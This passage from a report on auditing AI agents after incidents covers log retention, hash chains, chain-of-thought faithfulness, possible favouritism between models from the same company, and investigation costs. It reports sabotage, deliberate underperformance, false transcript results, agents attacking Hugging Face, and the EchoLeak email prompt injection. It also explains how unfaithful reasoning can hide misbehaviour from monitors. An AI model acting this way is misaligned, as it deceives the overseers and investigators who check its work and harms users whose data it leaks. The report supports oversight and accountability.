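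Their example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why this much detail matters. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and described in public notices what could happen, but did not explain whether the model had mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's or had recognised them as suspicious and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate instructions and the model's reasoning.

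Developers also have to keep logs long enough for investigators to request them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they kept nothing. If a customer's agent had attacked the payroll firm in the first section and the firm had noticed after six weeks, the developer might have had no transcript to hand over. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a fixed period and extending it when an investigation looks likely.

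Storage is a weak reason for deleting logs. If each of the twenty thousand agents in the payroll example produced two million tokens of text in a week, at about four bytes per token, the total would be 160 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Protecting customers' privacy is a better reason, but it hardly applies to a developer's internal tests.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that the companies whose services an agent uses can keep their own logs. The developer can't edit those logs.

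### How a chain of hashes exposes a change

A developer can make its own log tamper-evident by adding a hash to each entry. A hash is a number that a computer calculates from text. In a hash chain, the calculation also uses the previous entry's hash.

This toy version has three entries. Each hash comes from multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the number in the new entry, and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts from zero. In the right-hand column, someone has changed the second entry from 45 files to 5.

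| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opened 12 files | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Agent copied 45 files (changed to 5) | 29 | 89 |
| 3. Agent altered 30 files | 33 | 53 |

If the developer changes the second entry but leaves the stored hashes alone, an investigator who recalculates them gets 89 for the second hash, where the log has 29. The change also alters the recalculated third hash, although nobody touched the third entry. Real systems use much longer hashes. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses SHA-256, a standard method for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

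The developer could also recalculate every hash after the change, which would leave a consistent log ending in 53. An outside party can guard against this by keeping a copy of the latest hash. If a regulator received 33 on the day of the attack, the developer would have to explain why a log it produced later ended in 53. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that when a company keeps its logs entirely to itself, outsiders still have to trust the company.

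Depositing hashes takes little storage and reveals nothing useful about the log's contents. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a year of hourly deposits would come to about 280 kilobytes. The idea is also well proven. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it back to early work on time-stamping documents and notes that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses a related method across the internet. A developer could still rewrite anything logged since the last deposit, so hourly deposits would leave much less of the log exposed than monthly ones. Because a hash can't restore a deleted entry, the outside party would need a full copy of the log to recover one. The developer could encrypt that copy.

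### False entries and missing ones

If the agent copied 45 files but the log recorded 5 from the start, the chain would end in 53, the regulator would receive 53, and every check would succeed. If nobody recorded the copying, the first and third entries would form a consistent two-entry chain ending in 14. A hash chain would therefore have preserved the false results that OpenAI's agents put into their transcripts and the false shortfalls that Horizon reported to subpostmasters.

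*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) aims to add less than a millisecond to each event it records, but explicitly does not try to guarantee that every event reaches it.

Investigators can make up for missing log entries with a second record from a different source. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a teaching example in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log contains an approval for one of these emails, and the firm's mail system recorded its delivery, but a separate server that issues permissions has no record of a permission for it. If that server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim. To prove the claim, the firm would have to account for every email the agent sent.

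An investigator can sometimes make an adverse finding from a single authentic record, but needs a nearly complete set to reassure the public. If investigators find no misconduct in incomplete logs, then under Zhao's method it would usually be undecidable whether misconduct occurred.

A developer could help by depositing a count of its agent runs along with the hashes. If it told an outside party each hour how many runs had started, and later supplied 19,960 transcripts for 20,000 runs, the investigator would know that 40 were missing. The investigator could also draw a random sample from the full list, rather than from whatever the developer's search had found. The developer could still report a false count, but it would have to do so before it knew which runs would cause trouble. If it rented its computers from a cloud provider, the provider's records would make lying harder still.

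### What a chain of thought can prove

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what drove the model's answer. In a common test, researchers give the model a multiple-choice question with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, its chain of thought has left out something that influenced the answer. Ezell and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning behind its actions.

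Developers say this evidence is weaker for their latest models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to October 2026. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its chain of thought, and said the model can do many more tasks without writing one. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, but said its reasoning was still legible and informative.

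Outsiders can't easily check these admissions. Davies and Bearman note that the companies rely mainly on private tests that others would struggle to repeat. Davies and Bearman proposed five measures that developers should publish, including how faithful the chain of thought is and how much reading it improves on watching the model's actions alone. Each of the three companies had published some of these measures, but none had published all five.

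A less faithful chain of thought could make a model look better behaved. Suppose agents knowingly use a stolen password in 20 transcripts. If they write that the password is stolen 90% of the time, an investigator can expect to find 18 clear cases. If a newer model also does this in 20 transcripts but writes about it half the time, the investigator can expect to find 10 and may report that the problem has nearly halved.

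Investigators should therefore give more weight to an incriminating chain of thought than to an innocent-looking one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and it's hard to think of a benign reason for that. A model that writes nothing suspicious may still be misbehaving, because it may not need to write its reasoning down. Taylor and colleagues' models had learned to underperform directly in training, so they could do badly on purpose without reasoning about it first.

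When the *AuditBench* agent changed models' internal numbers to make their answers more honest, the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. An investigator who obtains a confession by altering a model should look for the confessed behaviour in runs of the unaltered model.

### Do models go easy on their relatives?

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and its assessments of agents from the same company were too favourable. No model from another company read the same transcripts, so the result doesn't show whether the shared developer was the cause. GPT-5.6 Sol might have made the same error with agents from Anthropic.

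An Anthropic experiment provides some indirect evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work. They then had the original model judge work by the saboteurs, by another harmless version and by itself. It found clear sabotage only in the saboteurs' work, but also reported subtler flaws in the harmless models' work, including its own. The original model could evidently recognise obvious sabotage by closely related models. The experiment included no unrelated judge for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the original model missed more than an outsider would have.

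A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could collect 50 transcripts of known misconduct by OpenAI's agents and 50 by Anthropic's, and have a model from each company review all 100. If each model missed the misconduct in 20 of its own company's transcripts and 10 of the other's, that would be good evidence of favouritism. If OpenAI's model missed 20 from each company, it would be poor at detecting misconduct in general. Investigators need to know which problem they have, because switching to a competitor's model fixes favouritism but may not help if the competitor's model is also too credulous.

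### Tools built outside the developer

Investigators don't have to use a developer's own software. Transluce makes Docent, a program for analysing AI agents' behaviour from their transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software for running tests on models and recording the results. Researchers have also released sparse autoencoders and other interpretability tools that anyone can use on an open model.

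| Tool | Main use | What the developer must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own software | Searching its logs and studying its models | The software, the data and usually the computers |
| Docent | Analysing transcripts | The transcripts |
| Inspect | Running new tests | Access to the model, but not its weights |
| Open interpretability tools | Examining a model's internal computations | The weights, or a way to read the internal numbers |

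A developer's engineers know its log formats and may have tools for its models that nobody outside has seen. None of the auditing experiments compared such private tools with public ones, so an investigator has little reason to assume the developer's are better. If the software is public, a second team can at least inspect the method and repeat the analysis on the same data.

An analysis that uses independent software can still depend partly on developers. Docent uses a language model to read transcripts, and the investigator has to choose which model. Transluce may use some of its own tools in its OpenAI assessment, but it has to run them on OpenAI's devices, using OpenAI's computing power.

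Outsiders depend on the developer most for interpretability, because only the developer has access to a closed model's internal numbers. In the experiments described here, no outsiders reproduced an interpretability result on a closed frontier model. The re-creation of the hidden-objective model comes closest, but it used an open model, and Marks worked on both studies. If a developer claimed after an incident that its interpretability tools had found no sign of deception, outsiders could not test the claim unless the developer opened the model to them.

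### What independent analysis would cost

Money does not prevent investigators from using a competitor's model. Wijk and colleagues used credits worth about $400,000. If a competitor's model cost about the same to run, a public fund could pay the same amount for a second reading of equally long transcripts. Doing this for ten serious incidents a year would cost $4 million, less than 6% of the commitments METR announced in August 2026.

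Permission is harder to get, because the investigated company may refuse to share its raw chains of thought and the competitor would have to relax its filters on hacking work. Anthropic and OpenAI have cooperated before, when they tested each other's public models in 2025, and they already offer some customers agreements to store none of their data. A similar agreement here would reduce the risk of leaks. But the competitor could still withdraw its model during an investigation, and it would gain commercially from a harsh report.

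No company can withdraw an open-weight model from an investigator who has already downloaded it. The investigator can keep the exact version, so another team can repeat the analysis of the transcripts years later. The investigator can also use the machines that run it to practise on open models like those in *AuditBench*. But open-weight models are often less capable, so an investigator who switches to one to avoid bias might end up with a model that can't interpret the transcripts.

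The machines are also expensive if they stand idle. As a rough illustration, suppose an investigating body spends $1.2 million on servers that last three years, $300,000 a year on power, space and repairs, and $600,000 a year on two engineers. The total is $1.3 million a year, or $130,000 per investigation if the body does ten a year and $650,000 if it does two. Owning the machines would be cheaper than paying $400,000 per investigation only if the body handled more than three large incidents a year. Several investigating organisations could share the machines.

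Search speed also matters. If 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens, twelve full searches would cover about 31 billion tokens. Servers that read 100,000 tokens a second would need more than three and a half days, compared with less than an hour and a half at the limit OpenAI granted. That delay would be serious in a six-day investigation but minor in a six-month one.

Human spot checks take the fewest resources of these options, and Treutlein and colleagues found they can make a large difference. An automated auditor tested their three saboteurs and two harmless models, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Its overall reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher then read some of the transcripts with the most worrying scores and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The auditor had detected most of the sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging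 and summarising them hid the evidence. The result may overstate how well spot checks work, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage and the researcher did similar audits for Anthropic as part of his job.

Checking passages at random is much less efficient when misconduct is rare. Suppose reviewers read 60 random passages of 5,000 tokens each, spending an hour on each at $200 an hour, and find no misconduct. They have spent $12,000, but up to about 5% of all the passages could still contain misconduct, at 95% confidence. In 1,300 transcripts of two million tokens each, that would be roughly 26,000 passages.

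Reviewers would learn more from passages that two unrelated models classify differently. If a competitor's model and an open-weight model differed on 300 passages, having people read all of them would cost $60,000. The reviewers would still miss any misconduct that both models failed to flag. To estimate how much, the investigator could plant 50 passages of known misconduct before the reading begins. If the two models together flagged 40 of them, their true detection rate for similar misconduct would probably be between 66% and 90%, and the investigator could publish that range with the findings.
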